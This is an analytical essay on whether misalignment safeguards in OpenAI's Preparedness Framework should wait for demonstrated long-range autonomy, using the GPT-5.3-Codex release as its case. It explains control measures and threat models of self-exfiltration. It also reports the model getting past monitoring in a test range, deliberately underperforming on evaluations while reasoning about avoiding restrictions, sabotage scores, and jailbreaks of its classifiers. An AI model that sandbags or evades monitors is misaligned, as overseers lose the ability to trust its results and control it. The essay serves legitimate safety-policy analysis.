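# Whether safeguards for cyber-capable AI models should wait for demonstrated long-range autonomy

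## What a safeguard threshold is and what autonomy adds to it

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models and what protections it will add if it finds them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the developer must add new protections. Skill at attacking computer systems is one of the abilities they most often cover.

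A model can be excellent at finding software flaws and still be unable to work for long without human direction. Whether such a model should already have the full set of safeguards became a public dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said that one class of safeguards was required only if the model could also operate on its own for long periods.

### From threat model to safeguard

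The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. For instance, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time.

The developer starts with a threat model, which is an account of how the harm would come about. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, build theirs from an attacker, a means of harm and a target. In one of their examples, an AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and so perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", a higher tier of attacker. They recommend testing the easiest scenarios first, because a model too weak for those is unlikely to be a worry in others.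 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, far more harm than an ordinary ransomware attack causes.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the threat becomes a practical concern. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

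Developers cannot test the threat directly, since that would mean letting a model attack a real power grid. Instead they run proxy evaluations, which test something easier to measure that stands in for the ability of interest. A common one is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is more demanding because the model must chain break-ins together to move through a simulated network. OpenAI decides beforehand which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results alongside any other evidence, may ask for deeper tests, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Leadership makes the final decision, so whether a model has crossed a threshold is a judgement based only partly on test scores.

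Proxies can overstate or understate what a model can do. A high score on a capture-the-flag exercise may overstate it, because these exercises follow scripted attack paths and test skills in isolation, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better software around the same model may draw out more. Results also become outdated quickly. On one capture-the-flag exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

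The safeguard becomes required once the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. The condition that makes it required is called the trigger. OpenAI puts the supporting argument in a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the harm could still happen in the planned deployment, the measures against each, how well those measures work and how much risk remains.

### The malicious user and the misaligned model

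A model that is good at hacking can cause severe harm in two ways. Somebody can use it to attack others, or the model can take harmful steps that nobody asked for, against outsiders or against the company that runs it. OpenAI speaks of a malicious user and a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions. Other companies make a similar distinction. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes xAI on "malicious use and loss of control", and Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for misuse and misalignment.

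Misuse safeguards are meant to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and hardens it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. The developer also monitors usage, bans offenders, and may require proof of identity before unlocking the more dangerous functions.

Misalignment safeguards restrict and monitor what a model does with the systems it can reach. In OpenAI's examples, a second AI system watches the model's actions, people approve the risky ones, and every action goes into a log that the model cannot edit. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with few credentials and limited internet access. Evidence that the model reliably follows instructions, or behaves well in situations its instructions don't cover, also counts as a safeguard.

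Safeguards against misuse and safeguards against misalignment mostly cannot replace each other. Checking customers' identities does not stop a model from breaking out of its test environment while running an engineer's routine job, and sandboxing the company's research computers does not stop a customer abroad from getting a model's help with an intrusion. The two kinds overlap somewhat, because a model that firmly refuses harmful requests may also decline to take a harmful step of its own. OpenAI lets its misuse safeguards supplement those against misalignment, but not substitute for them.

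Much of the argument about misalignment safeguards concerns internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that the most advanced systems will be used there first, including for privileged tasks such as automating AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that internal systems differ from released ones in their configuration, their access and the stakes of the work they do. It also finds that legal obligations mostly take effect at release, so safeguards for internal use depend heavily on the developer's own framework.

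But misuse and misalignment can each occur both inside and outside the company. Misuse could happen inside because company researchers often work with "helpful-only" variants that lack the guardrails of public models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes the danger that a malicious employee could use one for a massive cyberattack. A released model that exceeds its instructions on a customer's network would be an example of misalignment outside the company. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the protections for external deployment cover both misuse and misalignment, while those for internal deployment centre on alignment tests and close monitoring.

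### Why autonomy matters differently to each

Long-range autonomy is, roughly, the ability to carry out all the steps of a long task, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Suppose a model without this ability finds software flaws as well as the best human specialists do. After about an hour of unsupervised work, it starts repeating steps, loses track of which machines it has entered, and eventually stalls.

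For a capable criminal group, this weakness is only a nuisance. A member of the group can keep the notes, restart the model every hour, tell it what it has already found and point it at the next machine, while the model supplies the expertise. That expertise can be dangerous well before any model can run an attack by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, raises this possibility when it objects that OpenAI's High threshold requires "automating" although AI systems might first "massively boost humans". Misuse is a danger even without autonomy, but more autonomy would make it worse. One operator could supervise a hundred intrusions where he now supervises three, and OpenAI told Axios that models able to run longer unattended were opening the way to brute-force attacks.

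Now suppose the same model, working inside the company with nobody directing it, starts to act against its developer's wishes. It may well find a vulnerability in its sandbox within an hour. To do severe damage, it would then have to move through the company's network, avoid the monitoring, and perhaps copy itself to an outside server and keep that copy running, all without an accomplice to restart it when it stalls. Autonomy looks much closer to necessary in this case, which is the intuition behind waiting for it to be demonstrated before applying safeguards.

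A model that can work alone for only an hour may still have time for a harmful act that needs few steps, such as switching off a monitor or deleting data. The limit may also come more from the software around the model than from the model itself, in which case a better system for keeping notes could turn one hour into ten without new training. A model's autonomy also doesn't show whether it would do such a thing. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes OpenAI's concern that a model could steal its own weights or sabotage research, which would require hacking skill, long-range autonomy and a propensity to act this way. Neither of the disputed triggers requires evidence of that propensity.

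### Two triggers and the case that divides them

A capability-only trigger brings the safeguards into force once a model has high cyber capability. A conjunctive trigger also requires long-range autonomy. The table shows how both rules apply to misalignment safeguards, the class in dispute.

| | Long-range autonomy present | Long-range autonomy absent |
|---|---|---|
| **High cyber capability** | Due under both triggers | **DISAGREEMENT: due under the capability-only trigger, not due under the conjunctive trigger** |
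| **Cyber capability below High** | Not due under either trigger | Not due under either trigger |

The invented model sits in the upper right cell. Misuse safeguards are separate and apply across the whole upper row because every model there has high cyber capability. OpenAI applied them to GPT-5.3-Codex. The lower row covers only cyber rules, so a model with modest hacking skill could still need safeguards for other reasons, such as its knowledge of biology.

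How many models have high cyber capability without demonstrated long-range autonomy depends partly on how a company defines high cyber capability. OpenAI rates a model High if it can automate cyber operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets, or if it can automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model that meets the first criterion already has a fair amount of autonomy, so the clearest candidates for high capability without long-range autonomy are models that meet only the second.

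One argument that OpenAI accepts in defence of a deployment against misalignment risk is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", meaning that the model cannot carry out the harmful task by itself. The developer of the invented model could therefore use the model's weakness to its advantage under either trigger. The capability-only trigger would require it to write the argument down, back it with test results and submit it for review, whereas under the conjunctive trigger the same weakness would mean that no such report was due. In this case, the two rules may differ in practice less in which protections the company installs than in whether it has to prove its case.

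### Present, demonstrated, not ruled out

In practice, a developer has only evidence about whether a model is autonomous, although the table treats the answer as known. Three statements that sound alike require very different evidence. "Autonomy is present" is a claim about the model, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what anyone has tested. "Someone has demonstrated autonomy" means that tests or events have shown it. "The developer cannot rule autonomy out" means only that the evidence is too weak to exclude it, which may be true even of a model that has no autonomy.

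A model may be capable of autonomous attacks even if tests have not demonstrated it. Suppose testers give a hypothetical model 20 attack exercises, each requiring a full day of unsupervised work, and it fails them all. A model with a true success rate of 14% would also fail all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers cannot rule out a rate of about that size at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a roughly 78% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.86¹⁰). This assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the testers got the model's best performance.

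Ruling out an ability therefore requires what researchers call an inability argument, which takes substantial work. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), the developer must choose proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not do the real task either. The model must still fail after the developer has trained it on those tasks, and the testers must be about as good at devising harmful strategies as the users and the model would be. The argument must also hold for the whole period of deployment, during which people may modify the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on such arguments early on and lose them as models improve, and that they must then show that a dangerous ability will not lead to unacceptable harm.

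OpenAI has used more than one of these standards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It also reported that it had no evidence yet of long-range autonomy and no robust test for it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a later model, Astra. It had not classified Astra as Critical, but it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

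The standard of evidence for autonomy can matter as much as the choice of trigger. If a conjunctive trigger requires demonstrated autonomy, a company without a good test for autonomy does not have to apply misalignment safeguards, however skilled its model is at hacking. If it is enough that the company cannot rule autonomy out, every model with high cyber capability counts as possibly autonomous, and the conjunctive trigger covers the same models as the capability-only one until somebody builds a test that can show a model lacks autonomy. This leaves two questions. The first is whether misalignment safeguards for a model with high cyber capability should wait for long-range autonomy at all. If they should, the second is whether they should apply only once the company has shown that the model has it, or for as long as the company cannot show that the model lacks it.

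## OpenAI's 2025 framework and its two readings

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had no rule about models that combine hacking skill with autonomy. OpenAI tracked four risks separately: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated each from low to critical and would deploy a model only if every rating was medium or below after mitigations.

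At the medium level of model autonomy, a model could chain actions together and acquire resources, for example by renting a server. At high, it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase. At critical, it could survive and copy itself in the wild, escape with its own weights, or do AI research with no human help. OpenAI tracked autonomy partly because it would let people misuse models at scale and evade attempts to stop them. It also called autonomy "a prerequisite for self-exfiltration", a model's theft of its own weights.

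OpenAI wrote that its commitments took effect when any one category became more severe, "rather than only when they all increase together". It reasoned that this rule was safer because abilities in different fields improve at different rates. A model with high cyber risk therefore needed tighter security and further mitigations whatever its autonomy rating. The 2023 version had only one sentence on alignment, which applied only at the critical level, where OpenAI wanted dependable evidence that a model would not begin critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions.

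### What changed in April 2025

In version 2, OpenAI split model autonomy into three categories. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, alongside cybersecurity and the combined category for biology and chemistry. Tracked categories have High and Critical levels, and OpenAI tests for tracked abilities before each deployment the framework covers. Long-range autonomy became a "research category", and so did autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown. Research categories have no levels, but OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for them, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

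To qualify for tracking, an ability must threaten a harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that self-improvement posed a distinct risk and needed different tests, while the threat models for the other two abilities were not yet mature enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, strongly disliked the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he argued that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that OpenAI should track it at the top level. His objection matters for the conjunctive trigger, which requires somebody to decide whether a model has long-range autonomy. A research category has no fixed threshold for that decision and does not require OpenAI to run a test before a release.

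OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to "execute a long-horizon sequence of actions sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model" without human direction. Its example is a cyberattack, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access or help) if the attack needs it. The definition doesn't specify a number of hours or steps, so the required length of the sequence depends on the harm in question.

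### The row for High cyber capability

OpenAI set out its thresholds in a table with a row for each level of each tracked category. Long-range autonomy appears in only one column of the row for High cyber capability.

| Column | What it contains | Long-range autonomy mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation | No |
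| Associated risk | Attackers could automate existing kinds of attack and launch many more of them. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of all other risks | Yes, for the loss of control only |
| Safeguards | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment; contributions to cyberdefence | No |

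A model can reach High if it automates whole operations (the end-to-end route) or if it automates finding and exploiting flaws (the vulnerability route).

No other High row calls for misalignment safeguards. OpenAI requires security controls and misuse safeguards for a model with High biological capability, and only security controls for one with High self-improvement capability. It does not define "large-scale internal deployment" in the cyber row. The phrase might not cover a few researchers trying out a new model, or a training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that safeguards during training later became a more urgent concern.

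OpenAI also addresses autonomy in its table of research categories, where the "potential response" for long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment Safeguards Report if a model has High or Critical capability in any tracked category. OpenAI adds that, as the category matures, it will decide how autonomy should influence its governance, including the milestones for deployment safeguards.

Finally, an appendix on misaligned models lists five claims OpenAI could use to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which must be supported by evaluations of long-range autonomy showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes.

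### The case for the capability-only reading

The wording of the safeguards column favours the capability-only reading. OpenAI wrote other conditions into that column, limiting the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, but it did not include long-range autonomy as a condition. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears one column to the left, where OpenAI explains how a harm might come about. In its announcement of version 2, OpenAI also described High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments", and long-range autonomy has no such threshold.

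The conjunctive reading also seems strange because OpenAI was still studying long-range autonomy and had put off deciding how it should affect governance. On that reading, OpenAI had already decided much of that question, because no model without long-range autonomy would need misalignment safeguards, however good it was at hacking.

The appendix is even harder to reconcile with the conjunctive reading, because it lists lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can make about a model in a report. If OpenAI owes misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy, that claim would be false for every model that needs a report. The claim makes sense if OpenAI must sometimes report on a model that may turn out not to be autonomous. A defender of the conjunctive reading could reply that the appendix covers every tracked category. A model might be autonomous enough for a cyberattack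 but unable to complete the laboratory steps of a biological one, and in a report covering both, OpenAI could claim lack of autonomy for the biological harm. But that is a narrow use for the claim OpenAI lists first.

The conjunctive reading also makes the misalignment entry in the cyber row largely redundant. OpenAI's potential response to long-range autonomy already includes a misalignment report for any High model. If the cyber row implicitly contains the same condition, its entry adds only the standard that the safeguards must meet and the setting in which they apply. Lawyers usually prefer a reading of a statute that gives each provision some effect, and the capability-only reading gives this entry a substantial one.

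The 2023 rule that any one category was enough modestly supports the capability-only reading. OpenAI did not list dropping that rule among the twelve key changes in version 2. But the rule is older than the misalignment safeguards, so OpenAI cannot have written it with them in mind.

### The case for the conjunctive reading

The purpose of the safeguards supports the conjunctive reading. OpenAI headed the column "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and its procedure for choosing safeguards begins with the plausible ways the associated risk could arise in the planned deployment. The cyber row describes one way OpenAI could lose control of its models, and the description opens with the condition about long-range autonomy. On OpenAI's account, the risk does not arise without that autonomy, so safeguards against it would have nothing to prevent. This view fits OpenAI's general description of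 a misaligned model as one that "autonomously causes the harm", and its 2023 statement that self-exfiltration requires autonomy.

The entry on long-range autonomy in the table of research categories also makes more sense as a response to finding that capability in a model. Taken literally, it would require a misalignment report for every High model in any tracked category, autonomous or not. That would include GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI treated as High in biology but not in cybersecurity. Yet the row for High biological capability contains no misalignment safeguards. The neighbouring entry on "Undermining Safeguards", a model's ability and propensity to sabotage the measures around it, supports this interpretation. It opens with the same words about High or Critical capability, but then asks for safeguards that are robust to "the discovered capability", which implies that the capability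 has already been found.

This seems right about the research categories, but it does not follow that the cyber row contains the same condition. The two tables are consistent without it. A model with High biological capability would need a misalignment report only if it were autonomous, while a model with High cyber capability would need misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use even if it were not autonomous. This may be because hacking is the skill a model would use to get past a sandbox or a monitor.

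The argument from purpose has a similar weakness. To select safeguards, OpenAI first works out how a harm could plausibly occur, and it records the result in the Safeguards Report. If a model's lack of autonomy makes the harm implausible, the report is the natural place to show that.

The capability-only reading therefore fits the cyber row better, though the conjunctive reading is plausible. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had intended the conjunctive meaning, and called its wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

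At least one outside reader had noticed the problem ten months earlier. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, the date of version 2. He summarized the cyber row as meaning that High capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. In a footnote to "probably", he added that the safeguards may apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". In another footnote, he considered the research categories and the lack-of-autonomy claim, and concluded that OpenAI might apply misalignment safeguards to a model with long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked category, but that all of this was "Potential" and unclear.

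Stein-Perlman defaulted to the capability-only reading, and he described cyber as the only category that clearly triggered these safeguards. His doubt still counts in OpenAI's favour because it shows that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity in February 2026. He wrote when no disputed release was at issue, and he had little inclination to be generous, since the same post calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety".

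### Who has to prove what

Even on the capability-only reading, a claim that the model lacks autonomy could satisfy the misalignment requirement by itself, because OpenAI can answer each route to severe harm with "one or more" of the five claims in the appendix. OpenAI lists protections that would support each claim, but the entry for lack of autonomy is "Not applicable", because the evidence consists of capability tests. A company could therefore meet the requirement without installing any new monitors or sandboxes.

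If OpenAI could measure long-range autonomy reliably, the two readings would be almost equivalent. For a model without such autonomy, the capability-only reading would require the company to write one extra report.

Without a reliable test for autonomy, the two readings lead to different protections. If the framework requires safeguards only when a model has both the capability and demonstrated autonomy, OpenAI owes nothing further. If capability alone is enough, OpenAI has to rely on some other claim, because it cannot prove that the model lacks autonomy. It could argue that the model has sound values or reliably follows instructions. Otherwise it must show that people and other AI systems oversee the model closely enough to stop harm, or that the model's computing environment prevents it from doing harm, both of which take substantial engineering.

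OpenAI was close to this position in February 2026. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and it did not monitor internal use in real time. It acknowledged that its monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

A report based on a model's lack of autonomy could also become outdated. OpenAI applies the framework again when a significant change in deployment makes an existing report no longer applicable, so better software around the model could require OpenAI to make its case again.

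Outsiders would learn less under the conjunctive reading. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for tracked categories and, for models beyond High, information about their safeguards. As Stein-Perlman pointed out, this promise doesn't cover the research categories, including long-range autonomy, which may determine whether misalignment safeguards apply. OpenAI could conclude that a model lacks long-range autonomy and publish little of the evidence.

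On either reading, OpenAI decides whether its own evidence is good enough. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, classified the framework's provisions by how firmly they bind decision-makers. They found requests for safety measures but no demands. The chief executive, for instance, may reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without the group, although the board can reverse a decision. The paper counts a provision as a demand only if nobody can work around it, a severe standard that few company policies would meet.

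Still, Coggins and colleagues identify a limit on reading the framework as a statute. OpenAI interprets the word "require" in the cyber row, applies it and can amend it. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the advisory group decides. But the framework has no procedure for resolving doubts about which safeguards a covered model needs, so that question falls to the company's leadership. The exact wording became more important in January 2026, when California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, as Nolan explains.

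### How much autonomy High cyber capability already includes

The two conditions of the conjunctive trigger overlap, because a model that reaches High by the end-to-end route would already meet most of OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy.

The two differ, however. In 2023, OpenAI specified "without human intervention" for both routes to high cyber risk. In version 2, it kept those words for Critical but dropped them from High. A model might therefore count as automating an operation even if a person chooses the target, supplies the strategy or restarts the model when it fails. Long-range autonomy also includes social engineering when the attack requires it, which the High threshold does not mention. The attack must also be big enough to matter. OpenAI describes the operations that could cause severe harm as sustained campaigns with persistence and coordination, which go well beyond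 a single successful break-in.

The vulnerability route appears to need much less autonomy, so the conjunctive trigger should make the most difference for a model that qualifies by that route alone. But OpenAI considers a model High only if it does well on tests of discovering advanced exploits, automating attacks from end to end, and operating consistently. It requires all three skills because it found that every past cyber incident it studied that had caused severe harm, by either route, had demanded them. A model that could only find and exploit flaws would therefore fail OpenAI's tests, although it seems to meet the written threshold.

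A model that passes these tests has shown some autonomy, but perhaps not much. On its cyber ranges, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81). The ranges also do not yet represent hardened targets, whose defenders might notice and disrupt the attack. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 range scenarios but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular used to test multi-stage operations under realistic constraints.

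OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown "proficiency in autonomous operations", but that it did not yet have evidence of long-range autonomy in the model. Both statements can be true, because a model can complete some attacks alone without being able to sustain a campaign. But for cyber capability, OpenAI asked only whether it could rule the ability out. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, the cyber range results would have made long-range autonomy hard to rule out, and the two readings would probably have led to the same safeguards.

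## The GPT-5.3-Codex release and the dispute over it

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The coding model can write software, run it and fix the errors over many steps, and a person can watch and redirect it as it works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, which describes the previous model's tests and safeguards, rated that model below the High threshold in cybersecurity but predicted that models would cross it "in the near future".

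Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" without qualification, as Fortune (2026) reported. But OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High and was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI had some evidence for presuming that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability. It had set "canary thresholds", scores that warn that a model may have reached High, on three benchmarks. Each benchmark tests one skill that OpenAI expects of a High model: finding exploits, automating whole attacks or operating consistently. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, and GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI considered this "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the benchmarks are easier than real attacks on well-defended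 targets.

### The tests behind the High rating

To test whether the model could find and exploit flaws, OpenAI used public capture-the-flag challenges that its in-house expert had graded as professional level. The challenges involved attacking web applications, breaking cryptography, or taking apart a compiled program to find its weakness, and each solution had to chain at least two exploitation steps. The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed, which measures a model's best performance rather than its usual one. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex, so this benchmark does not explain the new rating.

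OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, a public collection of real web application vulnerabilities. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble setting up the others. The model received a general description of its task but no source code or details of the flaw, so it had to probe each application from outside. OpenAI's experts regard these flaws as fairly easy to find. OpenAI tested whether the model could find them on a single attempt, since an attacker who fails often is easier to detect. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. Each model made three attempts at each challenge, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance.

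The cyber range showed a much larger improvement. In each scenario, the model received only an abstract goal and had to plan the attack itself. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed 9, one more than GPT-5.2-Codex, so a difference of one scenario probably means little, but a difference of four is harder to dismiss. Four of the scenarios were new and included harder tasks such as evading defences. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of these, and the two older models passed none.

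Two of the successes bear on autonomy. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, locate a copy, work out the program's weakness and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI supplied some of the technical details. In another, the model had to control a machine over unreliable connections, which took repeated guessing, waiting and retrying. OpenAI called this success a sign of "stronger long-horizon control and recovery behaviors".

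In two scenarios, the model also reached its goal by exploiting unintended weaknesses in the test environment. In one, it got around monitoring that had initially stopped it. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar approaches without success. This behaviour is evidence that the model can get past the controls around it, the skill that worries OpenAI in a misaligned model. It is not evidence of misalignment, because OpenAI had asked the model to attack the network.

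OpenAI concluded that the model kept making coherent progress across these scenarios, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency", and counted this as support for the High cyber rating. Later in the same document, it wrote that it had no evidence yet of long-range autonomy. The two statements are compatible, particularly because the simulated networks contained less clutter than real ones, which made the best route easier to find. Still, OpenAI used signs of growing autonomy to help establish one of the trigger's two required conditions, High cyber capability, and then treated the other, long-range autonomy, as unmet.

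### What outside testers found

Irregular, the security company that also ran CyScenarioBench, tested the model on three other groups of challenges. OpenAI published the average success rates.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 75% | 80% |
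| Evading detection and defences | 53% | 52% | 53% |

These results do not show the jump that OpenAI saw on its own range. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model that OpenAI had not rated High in cyber, did at least as well in every group. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular did not run all the models in the same software. Even so, most of the evidence for a change in capability comes from OpenAI's internal range.

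Irregular's tests also showed that the model's autonomy was limited in one sense. Irregular allowed it up to 1,000 turns per challenge and let it work without stopping for approval, but the model often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and Irregular then restarted it. A short script could do the restarting, so this limit would do little to hinder anyone building a system to keep the model going.

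The system card's best evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy is that it solved none of the CyScenarioBench challenges. To solve them, a model must choose well between branches of an attack and recover from unexpected situations. OpenAI did not report how many challenges there were or how many times the model tried each one, so readers cannot calculate which success rates the result rules out.

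The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, supplied the best evidence on the other side. When it used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for unknown bugs in open and closed software, it observed that the model was still producing new results after at least 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and tens of hours of analysis. The model can work this long because of compaction, which condenses its earlier work when its working memory fills up. OpenAI had introduced compaction with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as working coherently over "millions of tokens in a single task".

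Tens of hours is far longer than the one hour that the invented model in the first section worked before stalling. But searching for bugs differs from running an attack because nobody is trying to stop the search, and a mistake usually only wastes time. OpenAI also did not report how much direction CAISI's experts gave the model. The observation shows that the model can keep working for a long time, but not that it could manage a whole campaign alone. It is most relevant to models that reach High by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

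Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined whether GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage another AI system during training when told to, for example by inserting a hidden backdoor. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than human machine-learning practitioners. The tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide its work from realistic monitoring. Apollo still warned that the results could weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to cause harm. The argument that a model is safe because it lacks autonomy is one of these, and some forms of sabotage may need very little autonomy.

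Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived its testers, but that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on question-and-answer tests in fields such as biology and chemistry, including when nobody had given it a reason to. In some cases, it reasoned explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. There is no evidence that the underperformance affected any cyber result, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating a failed test as proof that the model lacks an ability.

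### The safeguards OpenAI did apply

Once OpenAI had presumed that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, it had to guard against misuse and wrote a Safeguards Report on how it did so. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI system judges how dangerous they are. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company diverts high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. Users who often do advanced security work must verify their identity to keep full access.

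These safeguards had known weaknesses. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 3,526 hours attacking the second AI system. They found six universal jailbreaks, each of which produced prohibited answers to all six test requests, and another 14 that worked on most of them. The UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to write a jailbreak that fits in a single message. With up to 200 tries per request, the institute got prohibited answers to about 78% of the requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk acceptable, because such prompts take effort to find and its monitoring could catch the people who use them.

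OpenAI accepted those holes, which shows that a Safeguards Report can succeed despite known weaknesses. A report on misalignment would presumably have faced a similar standard.

### What OpenAI wrote about autonomy

OpenAI discussed misalignment in a short section near the end of the system card. It said its work on cyber risk had mostly concerned misuse, which it considered the most immediate danger. But it acknowledged that high cyber capability "can remove a key bottleneck" to some risks of internal deployment, such as a model stealing its own weights. It wrote that it did "not yet have evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had the inclination or the long-range autonomy for this.

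Evidence on autonomy was lacking partly because OpenAI, which had no robust test or threshold for it, "had to lean on proxy evaluations". The only one it named was Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who had opposed demoting autonomy to a research category, reports the scores in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

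Scores on the benchmark that OpenAI named as a proxy for long-range autonomy were therefore rising quickly. A high score does not demonstrate such autonomy, because completing separate tasks at a terminal is much easier than sustaining an attack campaign. But OpenAI had not decided what score would count as a warning, so the benchmark could not show that the model lacked autonomy either. Someone had to judge whether it did.

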